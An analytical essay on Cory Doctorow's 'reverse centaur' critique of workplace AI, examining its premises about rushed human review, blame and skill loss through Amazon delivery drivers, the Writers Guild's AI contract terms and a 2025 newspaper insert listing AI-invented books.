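# The reverse centaur argument and the loss of skill in AI-assisted work

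## The argument and the terms it uses

The reverse centaur argument is a criticism of how employers use artificial intelligence (AI), made by Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist, journalist and digital rights activist. He argues that firms buy AI to dismiss staff, and that the people who keep their jobs end up working for the machine. In his account, they check its output faster than anyone could check it well, and they take the blame for errors they miss. Separate research, much of it on medicine and aviation, examines how relying on automated tools affects people's skills. It bears on Doctorow's argument because, if working with a machine weakens the skill needed to check its output, human checking becomes a less effective safeguard the longer a firm relies on it.

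### Centaurs

In Greek myth a centaur has the head and torso of a man and the body of a horse. Chess players borrowed the word for a person who plays with a computer's help. On the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, traced this use to December 2001, when a member of an online chess forum explained that "centaur chess", more commonly called "advanced chess", meant playing with permitted computer assistance. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, promoted such games as "advanced chess". Some writers also credit him with the term "centaur", but contributors to the mailing list could not confirm it. The best-known result came in 2005, when two amateurs with ordinary desktop computers beat chess masters who had better hardware and software, at a tournament open to any combination of people and machines.

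Doctorow extends the word "centaur" well beyond chess to anyone who uses a machine as an assistant and decides when and how to use it. His definition includes a person driving a car or typing with autocomplete. A reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine that sets the task and the pace.

### The history of "reverse centaur"

Doctorow's earliest known use of the phrase is in his blog post of 17 February 2021, *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*. He gives two examples. One is Mechanical Turk, the Amazon marketplace through which software farms out small tasks to low-paid pieceworkers, and the other is Amazon's warehouses, where robots bring the shelves to human pickers. He cites the *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor, who reported that a picker who walks around collects roughly 100 items an hour, while one who works in the automated system collects more than 300.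 His complaint is about pace and injuries, and nobody in these examples checks a machine's output or answers for its mistakes. A month later Doctorow wrote that Amazon "may not have invented the reverse centaur, but they perfected it".

Doctorow developed the economic argument later. His December 2023 column for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, contains most of it but doesn't use the terms "centaur" or "reverse centaur". Doctorow argues there that large AI models are expensive to run, and that people will pay only a little for harmless uses, such as pictures for a role-playing game. The uses that could cover the expense, such as driving and medical diagnosis, are ones where mistakes do serious damage. Somebody therefore has to review the machine's output, and paying a careful reviewer cancels the savings that made the machine attractive. Doctorow (2024),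 in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*, connected this reasoning to the older phrase "reverse centaur". From then on, his typical reverse centaur was a reviewer at a screen as often as a picker in a warehouse.

By September 2025 Doctorow had shifted his emphasis again, to choice. He wrote a second *Locus* column, "Reverse Centaurs", and a companion post, *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025). The paradox is that AI makes some users miserable and delights others. His answer is that the delighted users chose the tool and can stop using it. He gave the full thesis in a lecture at the University of Washington in Seattle on 4 December 2025, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, and then in a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026. In *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide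 to Life After AI*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) quotes a passage in which Doctorow writes that "the power relationships of the people who use the device" matter more than the device's technical characteristics.

That claim can be tested if the definition stays fixed and rests on facts that an outsider can establish, namely who chose the tool and who sets the pace. If "reverse centaur" meant "worker who hates the AI", the answer to the paradox would be true by definition and would explain nothing. A worker can choose the tool without setting the pace. For example, a freelancer may start using a chatbot unprompted because the workload is impossible without one. It may also be unclear who chose the tool. Doctorow concedes that he does not know whether anyone told the author of a notorious newspaper reading list to use AI.

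Doctorow does not claim to have coined the phrase "reverse centaur". He credited the idea of the centaur to "automation theorists" in 2021 and placed it in "AI circles" in May 2022, and in 2025 he wrote that both terms come from automation theory. He names no theorist in the 2021 post or in the Seattle lecture. His British publisher, Verso, comes closer to crediting him with the phrase, writing in the blurb that appears in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) that he "dubs" the worker a reverse centaur. The earliest example on the dialect society's list is from Spyridon Samothrakis, who warned in *PLOS One* of very low wages in an economy "where humans help machines". That article appeared in September 2021, seven months after Doctorow's post. Doctorow's is therefore the earliest use that anyone has yet pointed to, though this does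 not prove he was first.

The idea behind the phrase is older. In another message, O'Toole quotes the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who in 1969 imagined "a cybernetic Centaur or even Minotaur". A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, which reverses the centaur's arrangement of human and animal parts. In military ethics, *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* uses "minotaurs" for teams of humans under the command of an AI, in reply to Paul Scharre's more hopeful "centaur warfighting".

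### Who takes the blame

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an automated system's output before or while it takes effect. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) write in *Humans in the Loop* that the arrangement appears in everything from lethal drones to cancer diagnostics, and the law often affects whether the human stays in the loop. The job need not be a bad one. In an October 2024 post, *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*, Doctorow describes with approval how the Internet Archive indexes old journals on microfiche. Software picks out the first, last and contents pages of each issue, and an operator confirms them.

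For the worker who reviews output under worse conditions, Doctorow uses two borrowed terms, and he treats them as near-synonyms. They are not.

The term "accountability sink" comes from the economist Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), where it means an arrangement that stops blame from reaching whoever made the decision. Suppose an airline sells too many tickets and a passenger loses a seat. The passenger can shout at the gate agent, but the agent did not set the policy and cannot change it, and the managers who did set it never hear the shouting. Any fair-minded passenger can see that the agent is not at fault, so the blame reaches nobody. Doctorow instead applies the term to a person who gets blamed. He writes that the freelancer with the reading list was an accountability sink because the man's real job was "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

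"Moral crumple zone" fits that worker much better. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its owners.

On Davies's account, nobody is held responsible for a failure and complaints go nowhere, while on Elish's, the wrong person is blamed, often with their name and photograph made public. Doctorow has described both. In the April 2024 post, he wrote of chatbots that serve as crumple zones for angry customers, and of firms that shift the blame to "an unpunishable AI". But a firm that can blame its software has less need to blame an employee. His argument therefore requires that firms cannot easily blame software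 for failures in high-stakes work, so that they need a person to sign off on it.

### Three kinds of skill loss

People use "deskilling" to mean several different things. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes the management researcher Janet Frances Rafner's warning that it can erode "the expertise of individuals and the capacity of organizations", which are two separate losses.

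The oldest meaning of deskilling is job deskilling, the redesign of a job so that it needs less skill, whoever holds it. A craftsman who moves into the simplified job may still remember the old trade. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith who became a publisher, argued that managers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution. In his account, they study what a craftsman knows, move that knowledge into the planning office and the machinery, and leave a series of simple tasks for workers who are paid less and are easier to replace. Later sociologists objected that Braverman overlooked workers' resistance and the new skilled jobs that machines create.

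Skill decay occurs when a person loses an ability through disuse. The standard worry is about pilots who rarely fly by hand. Never-skilling occurs when a beginner fails to acquire an ability because a machine did the work that would have taught it.

Each kind of loss requires different evidence. Researchers can use job descriptions and wages to show that a job needs less skill than before. To establish decay, they have to measure how the same people work without the machine, before and after a period of relying on it. To establish never-skilling, they have to compare beginners who trained with the machine to similar beginners who trained without it. A study of one kind provides little evidence about the others, but public discussion often fails to distinguish them.

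In the Seattle lecture, Doctorow describes another way a firm can lose skill. He argues that employers most want to dismiss senior programmers because they earn the highest wages, but these programmers also have the experience to notice subtle errors. The firm loses their skill when it dismisses them, even if no individual forgets anything and beginners are still taught.

### The premises

Doctorow writes polemics and lectures, and he does not number his steps. Put in order, the argument runs:

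1. Firms buy AI mainly to cut labour costs.
2. The workers who remain therefore get too little time to check its output.
3. People are bad at catching rare errors in output that is mostly right.
4. When an error gets through, the worker takes the blame all the same.

Conclusion: the worker serves the machine and shields the firm, and the public gets a worse service.

The research on skill suggests a further premise:

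5. Reliance on the machine erodes the ability to check it.

Doctorow supports the premise about labour costs by pointing to how the AI industry raises money. He argues that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies because they expect employers to replace wages with software fees. Anita Jain, who reviewed the book for Washington Monthly, relays his reconstruction of Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI will be worth $16 trillion. In it, the number of workers in an occupation is multiplied by their average salary and then by 80 percent (the share of the wage an employer might pay for a machine to do the same work), and the calculation is repeated for every industry. This is decent evidence of what sellers promise but weaker evidence of what buyers do. The Internet Archive, a buyer of sorts, uses AI to speed up a project that could otherwise have taken years.

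The step from cost to **haste** is the part of the argument closest to a proof. Suppose a worker needs an hour to do a task, and a careful check of the machine's attempt takes 50 minutes. A firm that pays for careful checks saves ten minutes' wages per task, minus the price of the software. To halve its wage bill, it has to limit each check to 30 minutes, which is too short for a careful one. Doctorow gives Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, as an example of a firm that did pay for supervision. By his account, it employed 1.5 remote supervisors per car to replace one driver.

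But the inference depends on the check taking 50 minutes. Doctorow himself mentions programmers who ask AI for the style sheets that control how a web page looks, then open the page in several browsers to see whether it came out right. If this check takes two minutes, the firm can save nearly the whole hour and nobody has to rush. So the premise holds for tasks where a proper check takes almost as long as the work. How many tasks are like that is an empirical question, and the number may change as checking tools improve.

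Doctorow's point about **rare errors** combines several difficulties, one of which is attention. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him from August 2023 as saying that reviewing every decision and pressing a green button if it is correct turns into "just press the green button". Psychologists use the term automation complacency for the tendency to watch a system less closely the more reliable it has been. Doctorow compares the reviewer to airport screeners, who are very good at finding shampoo bottles but miss nearly all the guns and bombs that government testers try to smuggle past them, because real passengers almost never carry any.

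Another difficulty is deference, or automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Here Doctorow relies on a 2022 paper by the policy scholar Ben Green, who reviewed the research on human oversight of government algorithms. Even experts defer to the system, and training and explicit instructions do not eliminate this tendency. Showing reviewers the algorithm's reasoning tends to make them defer more.

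The last difficulty is that the errors can be hard to notice. A language model learns which words are likely to follow which, so according to Doctorow its mistakes are the most plausible ones. In his example, AI coding tools kept requesting a software library by the name it would have had if programmers named things consistently. No library had that name until a security researcher registered it for a harmless package, which numerous companies then pulled into their code. The example is good, but Doctorow overstates his case when he calls such errors "by definition" almost unnoticeable. AI systems also make gross errors, as he says in the same post, and a reviewer can catch an invented name by looking it up. The reviewer needs time to do this, which brings back the premise about haste.

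The premise about **blame** has the least support in Doctorow's own texts. His main illustration in Seattle is an imagined sales pitch to a hospital, in which a radiologist's signature makes a missed tumour the radiologist's fault. Green argues that officials can deflect criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the human who oversees it, but that does not establish whom employers, courts and newspapers actually punish. One of Doctorow's own examples even counts against the premise, because a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about a fare eventually got the money back from the airline.

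Bad checking does not automatically lead to a **worse service** either. To use invented figures, if a machine errs in one case out of 20 and an alert reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, one case in 100 goes wrong. If a better machine errs in one case out of 500, and its good record makes the reviewer so much less alert that they catch only 20 percent of the errors, only one case in 625 goes wrong. Showing that the public loses therefore requires comparing the machine and its hurried reviewer with whatever they replaced. That comparison has become more pressing because AI systems have improved a great deal since Doctorow set out this argument in April 2024. Those improvements do not help the reviewer, whose job gets harder as errors get rarer and who still answers for the ones that remain.

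The premise about **eroding skill** is also Doctorow's, though he gives it less room than the others. In the October 2024 post, again drawing on Green, he writes that experts who oversee an automated system "get out of practice" because they no longer work through the steps that lead to a conclusion. He may since have blurred this skill decay with "automation blindness", his name for the screeners' failure to notice things while they watch a machine, though a person can have either problem without the other. According to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book connects automation blindness with a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. But that study, as Scientific American reports, compared how many growths doctors found on their own before and after AI arrived in their clinics.

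Adding this premise changes the argument in two ways. First, human checking becomes weaker over time, because today's reviewers lose skill and, if beginners never learn the work, nobody will be qualified to replace them. Second, the loss of skill can affect centaurs as well as reverse centaurs. A doctor or programmer who freely chooses a tool, enjoys it and controls every detail of its use may lose the underlying skill just as fast as one whose employer imposed it. If so, Doctorow's remedy of giving workers control would address the haste and the blame but not the loss of skill.

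### Five questions for the cases

Whether the premises hold is likely to vary from one workplace to another. Five questions bring out the differences.

- **Who decides how the tool is used?** The answer separates centaurs from reverse centaurs. It includes whether the worker can refuse the tool, ignore its output or slow it down.
- **How much time does checking get?** The useful comparison is with the time a proper check would take, and with the time the job took before.
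- **Can a person catch the errors?** Even an unhurried and well-trained reviewer may fail if errors are rare enough or look enough like correct work.
- **Who pays for the errors that get through?** A worker may lose a job or face prosecution, a firm may pay damages, and a patient or customer may bear the harm while nobody answers for it.
- **What happens to skill?** The job may need less of it, the people in the job may lose it, or newcomers may never gain it.

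## Amazon drivers, Hollywood writers and control over the tool

In the United States, the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels have far less control over the technology they work with than Hollywood's screenwriters do. Software sets the drivers' routes, monitors their driving and scores them. The screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to write with AI.

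### A driver's shift

The drivers work for small contractors that use Amazon-branded vans and that Amazon calls delivery service partners. FreightWaves' *Amazon invests in more driver training, tech and pay* puts the number of these firms at 4,500 worldwide. The number of drivers is less clear. *Amazon Invests $2.1 Billion in Delivery Service Partners*, a 2024 news summary, credits the programme with generating about 390,000 jobs, which may differ from the number of people driving today.

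Adrienne Williams, Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas described Amazon drivers' work in "Driven Down", a report for the DAIR Institute, an AI research group. They drew on interviews with drivers and on Williams's own time as an Amazon driver. Doctorow retold their findings in an October 2025 blog post, *Checking in on the state of Amazon's chickenized reverse-centaurs*.

By his account, a shift begins with a meeting that is often unpaid. The driver has to keep at least nine apps running all day. The contractor is supposed to supply a phone for these apps, but it often doesn't work, so drivers install the apps on their own phones and grant permissions that let Amazon track them around the clock.

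The apps give the driver a route with hundreds of stops, which no human has checked and the driver can't change. Doctorow connects the bad routes to the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest path through a set of points. Ten stops can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software for long routes usually finds a good route instead of the best one. But good approximations exist, and Doctorow's most telling example involves a mapping error. Amazon's software treats addresses in the same apartment complex or office park as a single stop, on the assumption that they are close together. When they are far apart, drivers get a penalty for an unauthorised change of position if they move the van between them, and a penalty for taking too long if they don't. Drivers report the mistake but keep getting penalties day after day.

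Cameras and sensors monitor where Amazon drivers look and how they accelerate and brake. One of the apps, Mentor, gives each driver a score, but Amazon doesn't explain what it means. One man's score fell from 850 to 650 after he swerved to avoid a lorry whose driver had fallen asleep. In another van, a faulty sensor reported an unfastened seatbelt more than 80 times in one shift, and the driver struggled to undo the damage. Camera footage could presumably have settled both disputes, but the drivers say managers often discipline people without looking at it.

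Drivers photograph the parcel at each address. They can be penalized if the picture shows a hand, a shoe, a pet or a house number. Amazon doesn't publish the criteria, and drivers suspect this is to stop them from gaming the scores.

The quota leaves no time for the required breaks, an unpaid half-hour lunch and two 15-minute pauses. Williams and her colleagues calculate that someone who works through four lunches a week at $20 an hour gives away $40 of labour a week, or almost $2,000 a year. Drivers who miss the quota twice lose their jobs automatically. Those with low scores may get fewer hours and be assigned unpaid "homework" (videos and simulator exercises).

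The scores also affect the contractor's income. Amazon pays 50 cents per parcel if the drivers do everything the apps require, and ten cents or nothing if they fall short. This can't be a contractor's only revenue, because few could survive on it. A ten-hour shift at $20 an hour costs $200 in wages alone, which is what Amazon pays for 400 parcels at the top rate. But a drop from 50 cents to ten still gives the contractor a strong reason to hurry its drivers.

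The drivers face conflicting rules, since they lose points for braking suddenly and also for running late. One driver had an electric van that slowed down whenever he lifted his foot off the accelerator. Under the app's rules, he was supposed to slow down this way instead of using the brake pedal, but this didn't turn on the brake lights. When he slowed for a yellow light, a UPS truck hit him from behind.

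### What "chickenized" means

Doctorow calls this arrangement the "chickenized reverse centaur". A chickenized business owner bears the risks of a business without deciding how to run it. The term comes from the American poultry industry, where, he says, three big processors have divided up the market so that each farmer has only one possible buyer. The processor supplies the chicks and dictates the coop, the light bulbs, the feed and the vet. It doesn't reveal what it will pay until the birds are ready for sale, and the farmer carries the debt if the price is low.

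Amazon's contractors fit this description well. They borrow money for vans built to Amazon's specifications, hire drivers whom Amazon can veto, and train them with Amazon's materials. Amazon can end the contract at any time, which leaves the owner with loans, leases and vans that have no other use. The driver is the "reverse centaur", whose eyes, hands and feet follow the software's instructions. Many drivers are a little chickenized too, because they pay for the phone that monitors them.

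Doctorow also calls the contractor an accountability sink for Amazon. The term suits the contractor better than the freelancer with the reading list, because the contractor is much like Davies's airline gate agent. A driver with an impossible route has to complain to someone who didn't design it and can't change it. After a crash, however, the contractor is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone, because it carries the liability for a system it doesn't control. Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026) calls the arrangement "a liability shield" for Amazon against claims over road accidents and unpaid wages.

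The drivers' experience supports the premises about haste and blame but has little to do with the premise about rare errors. Drivers spot the bad map immediately, but the software overrides their judgment, so a more attentive or better-trained driver would do no better.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon describes the contractors as independent small businesses. It says its technology designs routes that drivers can complete within a set time, allowing for the volume of parcels and the difficulty of the stops. It also says that its mapping systems now correct errors automatically and that a $1.9 billion investment will help contractors raise average driver pay to nearly $23 an hour. FreightWaves reports that new drivers now practice with the electric vans' braking system. If the map corrections work, they would remove the problem of the distant "single stop", but they would not let a driver override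 a route that is wrong for another reason.

The drivers' stories are specific enough to be hard to dismiss, but they can't show how common such incidents are. People with grievances may also be more willing to give interviews. Doctorow's post contains no injury or turnover rates. To show that the software makes the job more dangerous, researchers would have to compare Amazon's rates with those at parcel firms that manage drivers differently.

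### Who employs the drivers

If Amazon is legally an employer of the drivers, it has to bargain with their union. The main test came from Battle-Tested Strategies, a contractor in Palmdale, California, whose drivers joined the Teamsters union in 2023. Amazon refused to bargain. According to HCAMag's *Amazon loses bid to halt NLRB proceedings over Teamsters dispute*, it had already cancelled the firm's contract by the time the drivers joined.

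In August 2024 a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces union rights, found that Amazon was a joint employer, meaning it shared an employer's duties with the contractor. The Los Angeles Times' *Delivery drivers at third-party company in Palmdale are Amazon employees, NLRB finds* (2024) reported that the board's spokesperson called this a first step. Amazon sued to stop the case and lost in a federal appeals court in December 2025.

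In April 2026, in the middle of the trial, the board's general counsel offered Amazon a settlement. Campbell (2026) reported in *Contested Amazon Joint Employer Deal Gets Judge's OK* that a judge accepted it on 18 May over the union's objections, without any admission by Amazon that it was a joint employer. The Teamsters asked the board to reverse that decision. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026) complained that, under the general counsel's own guidance, such non-admission clauses are mainly for cases not yet close to trial, and that Amazon received a second such settlement offer in June. Doctorow had called the Palmdale case the "one bright spot" for drivers, but the trial ended without a ruling on who employed them.

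The Teamsters have since turned to New York, where a proposed city law would license delivery depots and require safety training. World Socialist Web Site's *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (2026), which attacks the bill's backers from the left, objects that even the original version would leave Amazon in control of the pace of work and the surveillance. The objection also applies to the federal case. A ruling that Amazon is an employer would let drivers bargain with the company, but they would still have to win a slower pace.

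### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) negotiates a single contract with the major studios, streaming services and networks. The agreement that ended its 2023 strike included an article on generative AI. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces that article in full.

Under that article, a company can't require writers to use a text-generating AI program as a condition of employment, though it can require other kinds of AI, such as a plagiarism checker. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and have to follow its policies. Either side can therefore veto the use of a text-generating program. A company also has to disclose when material it gives a writer was generated by AI.

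The rules on pay and credit deal with a different threat. A studio could generate a bad screenplay for almost nothing and then hire a writer to "rewrite" it, which costs less than commissioning a new one. The contract allows this but removes the saving. Because AI output doesn't count as literary material, the studio must pay the writer the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the supplement for writers who start with no assigned material. The AI draft doesn't affect the writer's credit either. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the result, the second writer gets the rewrite fee, and the first writer's version counts in the usual process for deciding credits.

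So Hollywood can still have a kind of reverse centaur, a writer who spends the day repairing a machine's draft. But the contract weakens the motive for creating one, which the argument assumes is to save on labour costs. A studio that owes the full fee anyway saves nothing on that writer by starting with a machine's draft. It might still save money by hiring fewer writers. The contract's AI article sets no minimum number, but other clauses do. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that from January 2027, more streaming and pay-television series will have to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, the writer in charge.

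The guild's members approved a new contract on 24 April 2026, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). The contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds one more. Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), a company must notify the guild if it sells an outside firm a licence to train a commercial, publicly available AI system on writers' work. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The new term doesn't give writers a veto or guarantee them payment, and it doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model.

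The new contract lasts until May 2030, four years instead of the usual three. The guild says it accepted the longer contract to get more money for its health plan. Until the contract expires, terms that negotiators drafted less than a year after ChatGPT appeared will govern AI in Hollywood writing.

Evidence on how well the terms have worked is mostly indirect. The guild kept all of them through a negotiation in which it gave priority to health insurance, so the studios evidently find them bearable. The studios may be complying, or they may rarely have wanted to do what the terms restrict. The writers' freedom to choose AI may not have mattered much either. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* quoted one writer in 2023 who said every writer he knew loathed it. Enforcement also depends on people noticing violations. On its page *Artificial Intelligence*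 (2026), the guild asks members to get in touch if a company gives them AI material or asks them to use AI, but a writer who receives an unlabelled AI draft may not recognise it. A count of the AI drafts that studios have disclosed, and of the fees they paid for rewriting them, would be far more informative than the fact that the terms survived.

### Bargaining or copyright

Doctorow wants more workers to bargain across a whole industry, as the writers did. In a July 2026 interview with the British magazine Red Pepper, he said this was the only thing that had ever stopped AI "in its tracks" in the creative sector. That overstates what the writers achieved, since a studio can still use AI if it pays the writer in full. But the writers did change the cost of using AI for all the main employers at once, so no studio could undercut the others by refusing the terms.

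Many artists would rather have a stronger copyright law that made AI companies ask permission before training on their work. Doctorow thinks this would fail. He argues that 40 years of expanding copyright have made media companies richer and artists poorer. If only a few companies can buy a writer's work, they can make signing over any new right a condition of the deal. He often compares extra copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bullies then take.

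The guild's new clause on training licences offers some support for this view. It covers licences for which the AI firm pays the company, and leaves payment to the writers only as a subject for discussion. A law that required AI firms to buy more such licences would by itself enrich the studios first.

The guild pursues both remedies, however. Its contract reserves the right to argue that training on members' work is illegal, and in October 2026 the guild filed briefs in support of *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Copyright also covers people who have no union, such as novelists and freelance illustrators, though it doesn't help delivery drivers.

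The weakness of bargaining is that it requires power. Screenwriters could shut down much of an industry. The Palmdale drivers had organised at one contractor out of thousands, and Amazon could drop that contractor and keep delivering parcels. Doctorow would point out that their defeat is an argument for bargaining across the industry, but it also shows how far most workers are from being able to do that.

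### Is a reverse centaur just someone whose boss chose the tool?

In the same interview Doctorow says that "you're a centaur when you choose to use technology to assist you". If choice is the only difference, then anyone who has to use a tool their boss picked is a reverse centaur. The term would then cover nearly every employee, from the cashier who didn't choose the till to the programmer whose firm insists on an AI assistant, and would mean little more than being employed.

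But Doctorow defines the reverse centaur differently in the next sentence, as someone who serves as "a peripheral to a machine" and does whatever the machine can't. A worker can fit one definition but not the other. It helps to separate who chose the tool, who controls the pace, and who answers for the errors, although the three usually go together.

A translator who enjoys machine translation might persuade her agency to adopt it, and the agency might then set a quota of 40,000 words a day. In an eight-hour day, she would have to read the original, read the machine's version and fix the mistakes at more than 80 words a minute. An archivist might dislike the software his library makes him use to propose catalogue entries, but he can take as long as he wants and reject any entry.

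For the argument about bad checking, the definition of a reverse centaur should rest on whether a worker can slow the work down and overrule the machine. The driver can do neither. A definition based on choice would make the translator a centaur and the archivist a reverse centaur, even though the translator is the one who will let errors through, for the reasons Doctorow gives. The archivist has a legitimate complaint about his job, but the people who use the catalogue have little to fear. Choice still matters, mainly when it lets a worker stop using the tool, but a worker who chose the tool at the start may not be able to give it up later. Once the quota is based on machine translation, the translator can't go back to working without it.

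The translator's agency sets her pace, and Amazon sets the driver's quota. Software passes on and enforces these demands, but people decided how much to require, so it is also a simplification to say that a machine sets the pace.

Who takes the blame for mistakes doesn't depend on how fast the translator works. At the same number of words per minute, the agency might handle its clients' complaints itself or hold the translator responsible for every mistake. Some laws require a person to sign off on a machine's decision but don't specify how much time that person gets to review it. A worker with too little time and no protection from blame is in the position Doctorow describes, whether or not they like the software.

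### Old management with new equipment

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the drivers' problem is ordinary close management. Employers set quotas, timed workers and shifted risk onto contractors long before vans had cameras, and chickenization doesn't require a computer. Software that plans the route for the driver to follow also fits Braverman's account of managers taking planning away from workers.

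Much of this is right, and Doctorow would hardly object, but the equipment does change what managers can afford. No company could pay a supervisor to sit in every van and watch the driver's eyes all day, whereas a camera does this cheaply. A human supervisor can also listen to drivers. One who had sent a driver to two distant buildings as a single stop would probably hear about it that evening and fix the route, while the automated system keeps issuing penalties until someone at Amazon corrects the map.

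If Amazon removed the cameras but kept the quota and the per-parcel rates, drivers would have more privacy but would still skip lunch. If it kept the cameras but let drivers re-park the van, dispute a score with a person and finish late without penalty, most of the complaints in "Driven Down" would be much weaker. The harm therefore comes mainly from the terms of the work, which Amazon could change without giving up the technology.

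## A newspaper supplement full of invented books

In May 2025 two American newspapers printed a summer guide that recommended books that don't exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, produced much of it. He could have changed anything his software gave him but didn't check it, whereas Amazon's drivers notice a bad route at once but can't change it. Doctorow presents Buscaglia as a reverse centaur, though the evidence for that is thinner than in the drivers' case.

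The guide, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", was an insert of more than 50 pages that came with The Philadelphia Inquirer on 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May. Only five of the 15 books on its reading list were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The other ten were invented titles attributed to real authors. The list credited Percival Everett, who won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for fiction, with *The Rainmakers*, a novel about an American West where artificial rain is a luxury.

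Other pages had similar errors. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, looked into a quotation about hammocks that Buscaglia attributed to Mark Ellison of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. The real Ellison runs a forest therapy company in the region and once wrote about hammocks for a tourism board, but he had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia. Another article quoted a supposed Cornell University food anthropologist who does not work there and seems not to exist.

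### How the list got into print

King Features, a Hearst company best known for syndicating comics such as "Blondie", produced the insert, sold it to the newspapers and probably commissioned it. Defector's *Chicago Sun-Times and Philadelphia Inquirer publish huge summer insert* argues that Buscaglia is very unlikely to have pitched the project, and points to a similar King Features insert from 2023 that included an item about snacking under his byline.

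Nobody has established who edited the insert, if anyone did. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not find out who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's material. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had submitted a first draft, which the company apparently accepted without substantial changes.

The Sun-Times's circulation department bought the insert, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said that nobody there had reviewed it, because they wrongly assumed that King Features had an editorial process. The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the insert either, but both papers put their names on the cover.

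Melissa Bell, who became chief executive of Chicago Public Media in September 2024, had approved the continued use of such inserts. Telander, a former Sun-Times columnist, quotes her reasoning in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." He links the fiasco to the 2025 buyouts, in which almost a fifth of the staff left. The dates don't support a direct link, though the same shortage of money may explain both. The arrangement with King Features began before Bell arrived, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), Buscaglia assembled the package in February, a month before the Sun-Times announced the buyouts.

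A book blogger noticed the fake titles on the evening of Monday 19 May, four days after the Inquirer printed them. The next morning Buscaglia admitted to the technology site 404 Media that he had used AI, and the site broke the story in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

### What each party lost

The reading list had no byline, but Buscaglia took responsibility for it. "On me 100 percent," he said in a statement reproduced in *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025). King Features dropped him, saying he had broken its ban on AI and had not disclosed what he was doing. Bell wrote that Buscaglia would not work for Chicago Public Media again either, though *A modest defense of Marco Buscaglia* (2025) also quotes her as respecting that he "owned up to his mistake". Buscaglia wrote on Facebook that he wasn't sure his career would recover.

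The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the section and removed it from the digital edition. It now labels material from outside suppliers, and a new standards team reviews that material with newsroom editors. Bell published an apology of about 2,430 words that listed her own quick approval as one of five human mistakes. The Inquirer also withdrew the section and said it was looking for better ways to vet supplements.

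King Features has suffered the least in public. Its chief executive declined to comment to Ragan, and the Sun-Times said only that it was reviewing the relationship. The company gave inconsistent accounts of how many publications had used the insert, telling the Inquirer a "handful" and the Associated Press only two.

### Twenty-five hours of checking

Jason Koebler, the 404 Media journalist who pursued the story, had made lists like these as an intern at the *Washington Monthly*, where an experienced journalist supervised him and two other interns, and a fact-checking department supported them. Doctorow argues that Buscaglia had been given the work of "literally dozens" of people, which nobody could do alone without AI. He therefore calls Buscaglia an accountability sink, someone there to take the blame.

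Checking the insert properly would have taken roughly 25 hours if it contained ten lists of 15 items and each item took ten minutes. A novel would take less time, because a search for the title shows within a minute or so whether the book exists. A quotation like Ellison's might take longer, because the checker has to find the person quoted and wait for an answer.

Neither Buscaglia nor King Features has published the fee. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had sometimes seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, but he didn't say that King Features paid so little. If it did, and each item ran to 40 words, the ten lists would have earned him $180. Spread over 25 hours of checking, that is $7.20 an hour, slightly below the federal minimum wage of $7.25, with nothing left for the writing. At ten times the rate, he would have earned $72 for each hour of checking and could have afforded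 to do it. The case for Doctorow's reading therefore depends heavily on the undisclosed fee.

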